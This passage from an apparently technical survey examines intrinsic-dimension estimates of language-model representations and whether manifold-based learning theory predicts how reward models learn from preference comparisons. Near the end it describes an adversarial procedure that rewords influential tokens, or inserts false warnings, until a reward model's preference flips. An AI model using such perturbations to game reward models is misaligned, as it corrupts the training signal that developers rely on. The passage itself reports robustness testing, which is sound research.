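| Havrilla and Liao | Tokens from The Pile, final layer | varies by model | MLE, $k=20$ | 15.6 to 20.0 |
| Havrilla and Liao | Tokens from OpenWebText, final layer | 768 to 1,536 | MLE, $k=20$ | 15.6 to 18.7 |
| Mabrok | Tokens from WikiText-103, highest layer value | 768 to 2,048 | TwoNN | 19.2 to 22.1 |
| Mabrok | Tokens from WikiText-103, highest layer value | 768 to 2,048 | MLE | 23.1 to 29.8 |
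| Mabrok | Tokens from WikiText-103, final layer | 768 to 2,048 | MLE | 11.2 to 17.4 |
| Joshi and colleagues | Last token of a question, across layers | 768 to 4,096 | MLE, TwoNN, Gride | about 5 to 37 |

All these values are tiny fractions of the ambient dimension, but they vary. The choice of estimator alone can change the result by more than a third. For OPT-1.3B, one of the larger models Mabrok tested, the highest TwoNN value is 20.9 and the highest MLE value is 29.1. Mabrok attributes the gap to a known bias of the MLE in finite samples.

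The measured effect of model size also depends on the estimator. In Mabrok's data, the peak MLE value rises by about 3 to 4 from the smaller to the larger model of each family, while the peak TwoNN value rises by at most 1.4. In the final layer, the MLE value rises from 11.2 to 14.7 for GPT-2 but falls from 17.4 to 14.1 for Pythia. The increase in intrinsic dimension with model size that Havrilla and Liao found on The Pile may therefore not hold for other models.

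*A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models* (Janapati and Ji, 2024) compared TwoNN with the MLE at $k=50$ across many models, datasets and layers as a sanity check. The correlation was 0.7, so one estimator accounts for about half of the variance in the other. This agreement is enough for broad comparisons, but not for choosing the value of $d$ in an exponent.

### How the estimates change across layers

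In many networks, the estimated dimension rises through the early layers and then falls. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) found this pattern in transformers trained on proteins and images in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*. For three protein models of increasing size, the TwoNN estimate peaked at about 20, 25 and 32 in the first third of the network. It then dropped to between 5 and 7 for a long stretch of layers before rising again near the output.

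Mabrok found a rise and fall in all six language models. Joshi and colleagues found it most clearly in the output that each layer's feed-forward block adds to the accumulated representation. The accumulated representation itself changed more smoothly. A reward head reads the accumulated representation, so the sharp peaks in the feed-forward outputs have little direct relevance to it.

This pattern does not appear on every dataset. Janapati and Ji saw a clear hump on AG News, a set of news articles to sort by topic, but no consistent one on the duplicate-question dataset QQP. So the estimate depends on the input texts, even with the same model and layer. The final layer also needs separate treatment. Schulte and Rügamer leave it out of most of their plots for language models because a normalisation step there changes the vectors drastically. Reward heads usually take the output of that step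 as their input.

### Fine-tuning and examples in the prompt

Reward models are fine-tuned language models, so it matters whether fine-tuning changes the dimension. Janapati and Ji compared fine-tuning with in-context learning, in which the prompt contains worked examples and the weights stay the same. They used eight datasets and four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and estimated the dimension by applying TwoNN to the last-token vectors of 5,000 prompts.

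Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples for four passes left the dimension close to that of the original model with no examples in the prompt. In-context learning with five or more examples gave higher dimensions across the layers. When fine-tuning continued for up to 15 passes, the dimension sometimes fell at first and then generally rose, especially in the later layers. Higher dimension did not go with higher accuracy. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled as positive or negative, the fine-tuned models averaged 94.4%, against 83.2% with ten examples in the prompt.

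Other results disagree with these. Janapati and Ji report that Doimo and colleagues generally found a higher dimension after fine-tuning than with in-context learning on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. Joshi and colleagues found that adding examples to the prompt lowered the dimension of the final feed-forward output, whereas Janapati and Ji found that the average dimension across layers rose until there were about five to ten examples, then levelled off or fell. These last two results could both be true, since one concerns a single component and the other all layers. But we can't infer from any of these results how much the dimension would change in a reward model, or in which direction, because reward models train on far more data, and on comparisons of long responses rather than questions with one-word answers.

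### The missing measurement for reward models

We found no published estimates of the intrinsic dimension of a reward model's representations of preference pairs, and the closest work measures something else.

The principal component analysis by Luo and colleagues in the previous section did use reward models and preference pairs, but it finds linear directions in the differences between representations, not the dimension of a curved set. These differences can also have a different dimension from the representations of single responses. If 12 coordinates describe the prompt and 8 more describe the response, then $d=20$ for a single response, but the difference between two responses to the same prompt can depend on $12+8+8=28$ coordinates. The learning rates in the earlier sections use the dimension for single responses, because the network scores each response separately.

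*Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) applies TwoNN to a language model whose internal reasoning states contain information about reward. It samples the vectors within one such state, so the result describes variation within a single piece of reasoning rather than the variation between responses that a reward model's $d$ describes.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) varies the ambient dimension $D$, the number of coordinates in the embedding. On three preference datasets, total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate $D$, and the best $D$ depended on the dataset. A richer embedding fits more of the differences between responses. But it also separates responses that a coarser one would merge, and a single score then has to account for all the comparisons among them, including inconsistent ones.

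The token-level estimates in the table are a weak substitute for estimates on the vectors a reward head reads. A reward head typically reads one vector per response, at the end, but Havrilla and Liao sampled tokens from throughout a text, as did Mabrok. Joshi and colleagues used one vector per text, as did Janapati and Ji, but the texts in both studies were short classification or multiple-choice prompts.

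Pairing in preference data can also bias TwoNN estimates. The nearest neighbour of a response will often be the other response to the same prompt, with everything else much further away. Suppose the true dimension is 20 but half of the points have a ratio of 2 for this reason. The average log ratio rises from 0.05 to about 0.37, and the estimate drops to 2.7. Sampling one response per prompt avoids this, but the estimate then reflects little of how responses to the same prompt vary. Measuring that variation would require many responses to each prompt.

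### Schulte and Rügamer's critique

Schulte and Rügamer argue that the standard estimators do not measure the intrinsic dimension of neural representations. As part of their case, they tested the estimators on balls of known dimension, drawing 5,000 points uniformly from a ball and repeating this 20 times for each dimension. TwoNN and the MLE both underestimated the dimension, and the error grew drastically as the true dimension increased. Changing the number of neighbours in the MLE did not remove the error. The ambient dimension had little effect on the estimates, for instance when a 50-dimensional ball was embedded in a larger space.

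The estimates are too low because even a point's nearest neighbours are far away in high dimensions. If 5,000 points are spread evenly through a ball of radius 1, a smaller ball inside it needs a radius of about 0.65 to contain one point on average when $d=20$, and 0.92 when $d=100$. A neighbourhood that large extends past the edge of the data, so the assumption that points cover it evenly fails. For points spread evenly over a sphere, the distribution of distances implies a TwoNN estimate of roughly 55 when the true dimension is 100, and roughly 200 when it is 1,000.

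These figures also show that bias alone can't explain estimates near 20. If representations varied about equally along thousands of directions, 5,000 points would give an estimate in the hundreds. The low estimates therefore reflect some concentration of the data, though not necessarily on a 20-dimensional manifold.

The central argument is a proof about layers. It uses the pointwise dimension, which is the quantity that TwoNN, the MLE and Gride all estimate:

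$$d(x)=\lim_{r\to0}\frac{\ln P(\text{a data point lies within } r \text{ of } x)}{\ln r}.$$

A layer is Lipschitz if it stretches distances by at most some fixed factor $L$. Everything within $r$ of $x$ then ends up within $Lr$ of the output for $x$, so the ball of radius $Lr$ around that output contains at least as much probability as the original ball. Put into the formula, this gives an upper bound of

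$$\frac{\ln P(\text{a data point lies within } r \text{ of } x)}{\ln r+\ln L}$$

for the output. As $r$ goes to zero, $\ln L$ becomes negligible beside $\ln r$, and the bound approaches the dimension of the input. The dimension therefore cannot increase from one layer to the next.

A Lipschitz map cannot raise the dimension of its input, and almost every component of a modern network is Lipschitz (standard attention is only if its inputs are bounded). Yet estimates rise through the early layers of most networks, including the three language models that Schulte and Rügamer tested with Gride on 10,000 WikiText prompts. They conclude that even the pattern of the estimates does not track the true dimension. Underestimating by a consistent amount would not explain the rise, because the estimates would still change in the right direction.

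They also considered whether mixing several kinds of data could explain the rise, since different categories might lie on separate manifolds. The theorem still holds if they do. In image classifiers, the estimates rose even within a single category.

They also give a simpler result for language models, that the true dimension of the representations is zero in every layer. A vocabulary is finite, so there are countably many finite token sequences, and a deterministic model maps each one to a single vector. Every vector that occurs therefore has some positive probability $c$. Any ball around that vector has probability at least $c$, so the dimension there is at most the limit of $\ln c/\ln r$ as the radius $r$ goes to zero, which is zero.

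Taken literally, $d=0$ would make the exponent $2\beta/(2\beta+d)$ equal to 1, so squared error would fall as $1/n$. A learner could achieve this rate by estimating the reward of each response separately. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{500}$ sequences of 100 tokens, and the fast rate would start only once the learner had seen most of the likely ones. So although zero is the correct limit, it is useless for predicting how a reward model learns.

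### The link to spectral entropy

If the estimates do not track the limiting dimension, something else must make them rise and fall so regularly. Schulte and Rügamer found that in the early layers, the distances to the first and the 64th neighbour grew by similar amounts. Multiplying all distances by the same factor would leave their ratios unchanged, but adding a similar amount to each pushes the ratios towards 1, which raises the estimated dimension. The ambient dimension can't be the cause, because it was 4,096 in every layer of all three models. The average cosine similarity between vectors barely changed, but their length grew along with the distances.

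The Gride estimates most closely matched von Neumann entropy. To calculate it, they centred the vectors, computed the share $p_i$ of the total variance in each principal direction, and took $-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$. The entropy is high when the variance is spread over many directions rather than concentrated in a few. Across layers, it rose and fell in nearly the same way as the Gride estimates, in both language and image models. Schulte and Rügamer suggest reading the estimates as a sign of how widely the variance is spread over linear directions.

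A calculation with the 4,096-dimensional cloud from the previous section, whose variance falls as $j^{-2}$, makes this plausible. If the cloud is Gaussian, a TwoNN estimate from 5,000 points would be about 17, because most directions have too little variance to affect distances between neighbours. This is within the range researchers report for language models, even though the cloud contains no curved manifold. An estimate near 20 is therefore not evidence for the manifold premise in the learning theorems.

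Entropy and estimated dimension follow the same pattern, but their values differ. The cloud's entropy is 1.64, which is what about five equally used directions would give, while its TwoNN estimate is 17. The trigonometric curve has the highest possible entropy for 4,096 directions but a dimension of 1, which TwoNN would estimate correctly given enough points. So entropy cannot simply replace the estimators.

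### Dimension at a finite scale

Schulte and Rügamer's proofs concern the limit in which distances shrink to zero. A learner with a finite number of comparisons never reaches that limit. With cells of side $h$, its squared error is roughly

$$h^{2\beta}+\frac{N(h)}{n},$$

where $N(h)$ is the covering number, here the number of cells that contain data. The intrinsic dimension enters only through the assumption that $N(h)$ grows as $h^{-d}$. Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, makes the same point about transformers that use only part of their weights for each token: the covering number is what produces the exponent. What happens to $N(h)$ at scales finer than the learner can resolve has no effect on its error.

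A set can therefore have dimension zero and still be as hard to learn on as a surface. For example, a grid of points with spacing one millionth in a square of side 1 is finite, so its dimension is zero. But for any $h$ above one millionth, $N(h)$ is about $h^{-2}$, just as for the full square. With $\beta=1$, the best cell size is $n^{-1/4}$, so the gaps between points would make no difference until the learner had $10^{24}$ examples.

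The same reasoning resolves the conflict with the proof about layers. A sheet of card that is 0.001 thick is three-dimensional, but at a scale of 0.1 it looks two-dimensional. If a layer stretches the thickness a thousandfold, the third dimension becomes visible at that scale. The limiting dimension is still three, which is consistent with the proof, but $N(0.1)$ has grown and so has the amount of data needed. Schulte and Rügamer propose that a reliable estimator's estimates should at least never rise from one layer to the next. That is a sensible test for an estimator of the limiting dimension, but not for a measure of how hard it is to learn at a given scale.

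This reply preserves the idea that text has a moderate dimension, but it does not show that the published estimates measure the right quantity. TwoNN, the MLE and Gride all measure how fast the number of neighbours around a typical point grows with distance, over one range of distances. This is related to the growth of $N(h)$ but differs from it in important ways.

The first concerns scale. With $d=20$, $\beta=1$ and 100,000 comparisons, the best cell side is $n^{-1/22}$, or about 0.59 of the width of the data. Nearest neighbours in a sample are about that far apart when the sample has about as many points as there are cells, which is $n^{20/22}$, or roughly 35,000. For a million comparisons, the sample would need about 285,000 points. Havrilla and Liao used batches of 4,096. By the same formula, the distance to the nearest neighbour in such a batch matches the best cell side for about 9,400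 comparisons, and the distance to the 20th neighbour matches the best cell side for about 350.

The estimate would be similar at every scale on a true 20-dimensional manifold, but it would vary greatly with scale on the Gaussian cloud. With 5,000 points from the cloud, an estimate based on the 32nd and 64th neighbours would be about 10, while one based on the nearest two neighbours would be about 17. With a million points, the nearest two neighbours would give about 28. The dimension of such data would therefore increase as a learner collected more comparisons, so the learner's error would fall more and more slowly than any fixed exponent predicts.

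Gride can detect this because it gives an estimate for each scale. Schulte and Rügamer computed estimates at six scales for each language model but focus on the average, because their argument is about layers. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* reports an encouraging result from another field: its MLE values did not differ significantly for any $k$ from 5 to 1,000, as should be the case for data on a manifold. Whether a reward model's representations behave this way is unknown.

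The estimators also measure only how fast the covering number grows, not how large it is. Suppose responses fall into 1,000 well-separated topics, each a 20-dimensional set of the same shape. A point's neighbours all come from its own topic, so the estimate is 20, the same as for a single topic. But there are 1,000 times as many cells to learn, so if rewards in one topic don't help predict rewards in another, the learner needs 1,000 times as many comparisons for the same accuracy. Preference datasets cover many unrelated kinds of prompt, so this effect could be large, and nearest-neighbour estimates would not detect it.

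Counting the occupied cells directly would capture both size and growth. This requires more sampled responses than there are cells, so several hundred thousand in the million-comparison example, but it is feasible because it needs no human judgments. A developer could generate the responses, record the vector passed to the reward head for each one, and count how many balls of each radius are needed to cover the vectors.

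## Whether learning curves match the predicted exponents

According to the learning theorems, error falls as $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$. To test this, a researcher trains on datasets of increasing size, plots error against $n$ on logarithmic axes and measures the slope. The strongest support comes from pretraining, in which language models learn to predict the next word, and there is much less evidence on reward models.

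### The test on pretraining

Havrilla and Liao begin by proving a version of the theorem for transformers, the kind of network behind both language models and reward models. The manifold assumptions are the same as Chen and colleagues', but the target function has smoothness $\beta\le1$ and the labels contain no noise. The best-fitting transformer of a suitable size then has a squared error of order

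$$D\,d^2\,n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$$

up to logarithms. The exponent is also the same. The transformer needs only about $\log d$ layers, but the number of attention heads in each layer (the parts that combine information from different positions in a text) grows as $n^{d/(2\beta+d)}$. For $\beta=1$, $d=15.56$ and a billion examples, this is about 94 million heads, ignoring constants. The models that Havrilla and Liao trained have 12. The theorem therefore concerns a very different network from the real one, and whether its exponent carries over is a question for experiment.

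For the experiment, they set $\beta=1$, so the predicted exponent is

$$\alpha=\frac{2}{2+d}.$$

Models with 125 million parameters were trained on three datasets: OpenWebText, the SQL code in The Stack, and TinyStories, a set of synthetic children's stories. Dataset sizes covered three orders of magnitude. The slopes of test loss were between 0.10 and 0.15. The predicted slopes were within 0.02 of these and usually slightly too high. TinyStories had the lowest estimated dimension and the steepest curve, as the formula predicts.

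### How much the agreement is worth

An error of 0.02 in the exponent is large when the three slopes span only 0.05. Guessing 0.125 every time, without knowing anything about dimension, would have been off by at most 0.025. An error of 0.02 also greatly changes how much data is needed. Halving the error takes about 320 times as many examples if the exponent is 0.12, but 1,024 times as many if it is 0.10 and 141 times as many if it is 0.14. Most of the support therefore comes from the order of only three datasets.

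The prediction also depends on choices the theory does not specify. For example, doubling the width of the model used to estimate OpenWebText's dimension lowers the predicted exponent from 0.114 to 0.097, a difference almost as large as the tolerance. Smoothness matters even more, since a curve determines only the ratio $d/\beta$. An exponent of 0.12 fits $d=14.7$ with $\beta=1$ and $d=29.3$ with $\beta=2$ equally well.

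The theorem also assumes noiseless labels, but this is a less serious problem. Next-word prediction is noisy because many different words can follow the same passage, yet Chen and colleagues obtain the same exponent with noise for simpler networks.

A more serious problem is that the theorem bounds an error that falls to zero, whereas Havrilla and Liao fit a line to the total test loss. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model has a positive loss, called the floor. If the floor is half of the total loss, the slope of the total is half the slope of the part that training can reduce. A measured exponent of 0.12 would then mean a true exponent of 0.24, which implies $d=6.3$ instead of 14.7. Havrilla and Liao leave a bound on the log loss itself to future work.

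Published scaling laws show how much including a loss floor can affect the implied dimension. OpenAI's formula for the loss of its GPT-2-style models has no floor, while DeepMind's Chinchilla formula includes one. Havrilla and Liao quote data exponents of 0.095 and 0.28 for the two. With $\beta=1$, these imply dimensions of 19 and 5, although both formulas describe language models trained on broad collections of text. The studies also differed in other ways, such as how long they trained each model, so the floor may not explain the whole gap.

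### Later tests of the formula

Zoubeirou a Mayaki applied the same formula to mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of their weights for each token. The estimated dimensions were 23 for TinyStories, 32 for WikiText-103 and 45 for OpenWebText. Zoubeirou a Mayaki claims only that the predicted and observed exponents are "of comparable magnitude", and even this depends on choosing $\beta$ to fit. Curves of loss against data fit best with $\beta$ between 1.0 and 1.5, and curves of loss against model size with $\beta=0.5$, although the theory has a single $\beta$ for both. The paper also lists two different sets of observed exponents for OpenWebText, one beside the prediction for $\beta=1$ and the other beside that for $\beta=1.5$, even though the choice of $\beta$ should not affect the observed values.

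The two studies give different estimates of OpenWebText's intrinsic dimension. Havrilla and Liao estimated about 16 from the final layer of a model they had trained on it, which predicts an exponent of 0.114. Zoubeirou a Mayaki estimated 45 from the middle layers of pretrained GPT-2 models, which predicts 0.043 with $\beta=1$. Both found slopes close to the predictions from their own estimates. Since the text was the same, its dimension alone can't explain both learning curves.

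One check needs no estimate of $d$ or $\beta$. The theory also predicts that error falls with the number of parameters, with exponent $\alpha_N=2\beta/d$. Combining this with the data exponent $\alpha_D=2\beta/(2\beta+d)$ gives

$$\alpha_D=\frac{\alpha_N}{1+\alpha_N}.$$

The data exponent must therefore be smaller than the size exponent. The table compares this prediction with published fits and lists the dimension that each observed data exponent implies if $\beta=1$. The mixture-of-experts figures come from another group's scaling law, which Zoubeirou a Mayaki used for this check.

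| Published fit | Observed $\alpha_N$ | Predicted $\alpha_D$ | Observed $\alpha_D$ | Implied $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-style models | 0.076 | 0.070 | 0.095 | 19 |
| Chinchilla | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 5 |
| One expert | 0.182 | 0.154 | 0.197 | 8 |
| 32 experts | 0.156 | 0.135 | 0.265 | 6 |

Chinchilla comes close to the prediction. In the other three rows the data exponent is larger than the size exponent, which the formula rules out for any $d$ and $\beta$. The prediction is off by 28% with one expert and by 97% with 32. These failures mean that at least one of the formula's assumptions fails in ordinary language model training. Geometry could still matter, because the failed assumption may be that training finds the best fit or that the network is the right size for the data.

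### The same correlation without a manifold

Even if datasets with a lower measured dimension do have steeper learning curves, something other than a manifold could be the cause. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, Roberts and Sully, 2022) studies artificial data with thousands of independent components whose variances fall as a power law. These data do not lie on a low-dimensional surface, yet the error of a linear model on random features still falls as $n^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ describes how fast the variances fall.

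Maloney and colleagues then estimated intrinsic dimension from how the distance between nearest neighbours shrinks as the sample grows. The estimate was about $12/\alpha$ and did not change when they varied the number of components, so someone with only these measurements would see that low dimensions accompany fast learning, as on the text datasets.

Only the pattern carries over, not the values. With $\alpha=1$, the estimated dimension is 12, and the manifold formula with $\beta=1$ gives an exponent of 0.14 instead of the true value of 1. The order of three text datasets therefore can't distinguish between the two explanations. This fits Schulte and Rügamer's finding that nearest-neighbour estimates follow the spread of variance across directions.

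### How much reward more comparisons buy

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) has the most detailed data on reward models. The paper examines how much true reward a policy can gain when its reward model is trained on $n$ comparisons.

In their theory, the true rewards of all possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A random share $\rho$ of the responses is suitable for any given prompt. The policy may move only a limited distance $B$ from its starting point, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Its average gain over the starting policy is then at most

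$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{B,\ \ln(1+2\rho n)\}}.$$

The part with $n$ comes from counting responses. The comparisons involve at most $2n$ responses, of which about $2\rho n$ suit the prompt, and the policy has no information about any others. The best of $m$ normal draws is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$ above the mean, so setting $m=2\rho n$ gives the limit. The part with $B$ is similar, because picking the best of $N$ responses moves the policy a distance of about $\ln N$, so a budget of $B$ allows a choice among roughly $e^B$ responses.

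For example, if 1% of responses suit each prompt and $B$ is large, the limit is $2.3\sigma$ with 600 comparisons and $4.2\sigma$ with 300,000. Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can achieve this growth up to a constant factor by comparing every pair in a set of about $\sqrt{2n}$ responses and ranking the responses. Bradley–Terry noise in the labels changes only the constant.

In this theory, one response's reward gives no information about another's, so the theory doesn't involve distances, smoothness or $d$. Taken literally, it implies that a reward model is useless for any response missing from its training data.

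### The experiment

Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human judgment. They treated its scores as the true reward and used them to label pairs of responses. They then trained smaller reward models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so the smallest training set covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000.

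To test the reward models, Aouad and colleagues generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. They used the trained reward model to pick the highest-scoring of $N$ responses, and recorded the highest average true reward over all values of $N$. They also imitated reinforcement learning by giving every response a probability that rises exponentially with its score. In each of ten settings, they fitted curves of the form $a+bf(n)$ to the results from ten reward models, using four different functions $f$. The table gives the share of variance explained ($R^2$) in four of the settings.

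| Reward model and method | Labels | $\sqrt{\ln n}$ | $\ln n$ | $\sqrt n$ | $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, best of $N$ | exact | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, best of $N$ | noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, best of $N$ | noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion, exponential weights | exact | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The $R^2$ of 97% to 99% given in the abstract for $\sqrt{\ln n}$ applies only to the runs with exact labels. With noisy labels, which are closer to human data, the range is 94.7% to 96.3%. The fit doesn't depend on the true rewards being normally distributed. They were skewed towards low values for four test prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined.

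Of the other functions, only $\ln n$ is a close alternative to $\sqrt{\ln n}$. From 600 to 300,000 comparisons, $\sqrt n$ grows 22-fold and $n$ grows 500-fold, and nobody would expect the gain from choosing better responses to grow that much. For the smallest reward model, the difference in fit between $\ln n$ and $\sqrt{\ln n}$ was never statistically significant, and $\ln n$ fit slightly better with noisy labels. With exact labels, $\sqrt{\ln n}$ fit better for the two larger models.

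### Why the manifold theory could fit as well

Aouad and colleagues did not fit a power law with a free exponent, but one would probably have matched the data well. Over this range, $\sqrt{\ln n}$ rises by only 40%, about as much as $n^{0.055}$, and curves that flat are hard to distinguish.

The manifold theorems are about squared error, whereas this experiment measured the reward that a policy gains, which depends mostly on the few responses with the highest scores. A rough translation is still possible. Suppose that the gain approaches a ceiling and that the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to the squared error. With $\beta=1$, the gain is then

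$$a-b\,n^{-2/(2+d)}.$$

For $d=20$, this curve matches $\sqrt{\ln n}$ with an $R^2$ of 0.999 at ten dataset sizes spaced like those in the experiment. The $R^2$ is 0.991 for $d=10$ and at least 0.997 for every $d$ above 20. The scatter in the real data is larger than the differences between the two curves. So a theory with no geometry and a theory based entirely on geometry predict practically the same curve, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

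If the gap shrank as $1/n$, as the squared error does in the linear baseline, the gain would level off early, and the match with $\sqrt{\ln n}$ would be only 0.69. The results therefore favour slow improvement over fast, if the gap follows a single power of $n$ over the whole range. This may not hold at small $n$, where the reward model has seen only a handful of prompts.

### Curves of preference loss

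A more direct test would track the loss on held-out comparisons. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) did this in *WorldPM*. They collected 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, counted the answer with more net votes as preferred, and trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. They measured log loss on 12 test sets from other sources as training progressed.

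The results depended on what each test set measured. On tests with deliberately flawed responses, such as answers with inserted errors or polished answers to the wrong question, loss fell as a power law with more training data for all three models. On tests with verifiable answers, such as code and mathematics, the smallest model improved on none, the middle model improved slightly on two and got worse on some harder tests, and the largest improved throughout. On tests of human or AI opinion, more data did not reduce the loss for any model and sometimes increased it.

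Wang and colleagues call the falling curves power laws, but their main text gives no fitted exponents to compare with the predicted $2\beta/(2\beta+d)$. With $\beta=1$ and an estimated $d$ of 20, the formula predicts that excess loss falls by 22% between one million and 15 million comparisons. The predicted fall is 36% with $d=10$ and 12% with $d=40$.

Even with a fitted slope, the floor on the loss would be a problem for tests of opinion. If people agree as often as Ouyang and colleagues' labelers did, and disagreement is equally common on every pair, the lowest possible log loss is about 0.45, not far below the 0.69 of a model that gives every response the same score. If better training then halves the excess over this floor from 0.2 to 0.1, the total loss falls only from 0.65 to 0.55, and its slope is about a quarter of the true exponent. A true exponent of 0.09 would look like 0.02, which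 is easy to mistake for no progress.

However, the floor can't explain a rising loss. As training went on, Wang and colleagues' models relied less on length and formatting, while some of the opinion tests favor long answers. They suspect this mismatch caused the rise. The theorems assume that test comparisons come from the same source as the training data, so they don't apply to these curves.

Two other results are harder to reconcile with the idea that $d$ sets the speed of learning. All three models received the same answers, but only the largest improved on every test of verifiable knowledge. In earlier measurements, the estimated dimension of a model's representations stayed about the same or rose slightly with model size, so if $d$ set the speed, larger models should learn equally fast or more slowly. The largest model may have improved for a reason unrelated to $d$. It may represent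 correctness in a way that makes the reward smoother, which would change $\beta$, or closer to a weighted sum of coordinates, which would change the form of the reward.

Wang and colleagues also trained one 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 comparisons from the mathematics board alone and another on 800,000 from the whole site. The mathematics model scored 83.3% on the general benchmark RewardBench, and the whole-site model scored 84.4%. A method that learns the reward region by region needs data in every region where it will be tested. Mathematical answers leave most regions empty, so the mathematics model must have learned features that apply far outside its training data.

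Pretraining on votes also reduced the need for curated comparisons. The largest model scored 78.8% on a test of code correctness after this pretraining and training on about 7,000 comparisons from one dataset. It scored 75.0% without the pretraining, using about 100,000 comparisons from another dataset. The datasets differ in quality as well as size, but the scores suggest that prior training can matter more than a tenfold difference in $n$.

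### A test that varies the dimension

None of these experiments changes $d$ while keeping everything else the same. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) came close in image recognition, in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*. They used BigGAN, a network that turns 128 random numbers into a picture. Drawing only $k$ of the numbers at random and fixing the rest at zero gives a set of pictures with intrinsic dimension at most $k$.

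They made pictures of two dog breeds, basenjis and beagles, with $k$ equal to 16, 32, 64 or 128, and trained a classifier to tell the breeds apart. All the pictures were 32 by 32 pixels. The higher $k$ was, the more examples the classifier needed to reach a given test error. They then fixed $k$ at 128 and varied the picture size from 16 by 16 to 256 by 256 pixels. This multiplied the ambient dimension by 256 but had little or no effect on the number of examples needed.

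The theory predicts both of these outcomes, and the experiment is the best evidence that intrinsic dimension affects how real networks learn. But Pope and colleagues compare only the order of the curves, so they don't test the formula for the exponent. Fixing more of the random numbers also makes the pictures more alike, which may simplify the boundary between the breeds, so part of the effect could come from an easier task.

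Nobody appears to have published a test like this for reward models. An experimenter could run one by steering the language model that writes the responses. They would pick $k$ directions in its hidden activations and add a random amount of each while the model answers a fixed set of prompts, always choosing the most likely next token. Each response to a given prompt would then depend only on those $k$ amounts. Because text doesn't vary smoothly, the representations of the responses might not have dimension $k$, so the experimenter would still have to check by counting how many balls of each radius are needed to cover them.

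The true reward would be a known function of the $k$ numbers, and the labels would be drawn from the Bradley–Terry model. The squared error and the floor would then both be known exactly. With $\beta=1$, raising $n$ from 1,000 to 1,000,000 should divide the squared error by 7.2 for $k=5$, by 3.2 for $k=10$ and by 1.9 for $k=20$. These differences are large enough to measure, and the predictions have no free parameters.

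The test should use two kinds of reward, because what it can show depends on the reward. The first should depend on the same two numbers for every $k$, which avoids the problem with the dog pictures. A nearest-neighbour method would still learn more slowly as $k$ grows, as in the earlier example of a reward based on length. If a fully trained reward model did not, it would have learned to ignore the other numbers, and $d$ would not limit it. The second reward should vary irregularly with all $k$ numbers, and every method should then learn more slowly as $k$ grows. Repeating both versions with wider representations would check that the ambient dimension makes no difference.

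Aouad and colleagues could take an easier step with the data they already have. They know the true reward of every response, so they could calculate each trained reward model's squared error as well as the gain. Their 600,000 training responses are also enough for the ball count, which would need roughly 95,000 at 300,000 comparisons if $d$ is 20. With that $d$ and $\beta=1$, the squared error should fall by only 43% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. If the reward is nearly a weighted sum of coordinates, it should fall several hundredfold.

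## Where preference data break the assumptions

The manifold argument predicts a learning curve only for data that satisfy its assumptions, and preference data can violate at least four of them. The reward may not be smooth, the comparisons may not cover the responses that the model later scores, the labels may be unclear, and the labels may not reflect a single reward. Some of these violations slow learning, while others cause an error that collecting more comparisons does not remove.

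### Flips under paraphrase

A reward that changes sharply between similar responses has a low smoothness $\beta$ or a large Hölder constant $K$. With $d=20$, lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 1/2 changes the exponent from 1/11 to 1/21, so halving the squared error takes about 2.1 million times as much data instead of 2,048 times. A larger $K$ does not change the exponent but requires smaller cells.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tested whether small changes in wording can reverse a reward model's choice. The procedure starts with a pair of responses that the model ranks correctly and finds the five tokens in each that most affect the score. GPT-4o then rewords those tokens without changing the meaning. These steps repeat until the ranking flips, up to 15 times.

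One of the models tested was an 8-billion-parameter reward model from Liu and colleagues' Skywork series. In a safety dataset, paraphrasing flipped 41% of the pairs it had ordered correctly, compared with 31% to 53% for the other three reward models. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, paraphrasing flipped 63% of the pairs the Skywork model had ordered correctly, but it had ordered only 28% correctly.

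The paper defines instability as a reversal in the model's preference while people's preference stays the same. A flip that meets this definition is an error in the learned reward $\hat r$ and provides no evidence that the true reward $r^*$ is rough. Some of the flips may not meet it, because people's preference may have changed too. In one example, the rewrite of a careful reply about drinking opens with "Wow" and calls alcohol the person's "go-to", which some people would like less than the original. In another test, adding a false warning to the better response and a reassurance to the worse one flipped the Skywork model's preference on 36% of the safety pairs, but the warning might also put off human readers.

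The paraphrasing procedure also searches for the worst case, whereas squared error is an average. If the reward were wrong by 2 on 1% of responses and right on the rest, the squared error would be only 0.04. Paraphrases written without reference to the reward model's weak points would test average behaviour more fairly. *reWordBench* (2025) includes such paraphrases among its 28 ways of transforming benchmark inputs.

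Evidence from robotics also suggests that much of the roughness comes from the scoring model. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) gave models the same robot behaviour with differently worded instructions. When the rewording switched between describing the action and describing the goal, some general-purpose models changed their verdict between success and failure on more than half of the trials. Models trained specifically to give rewards were much more consistent. All the models judged the same behaviour and task, so the true reward could not have caused this difference.

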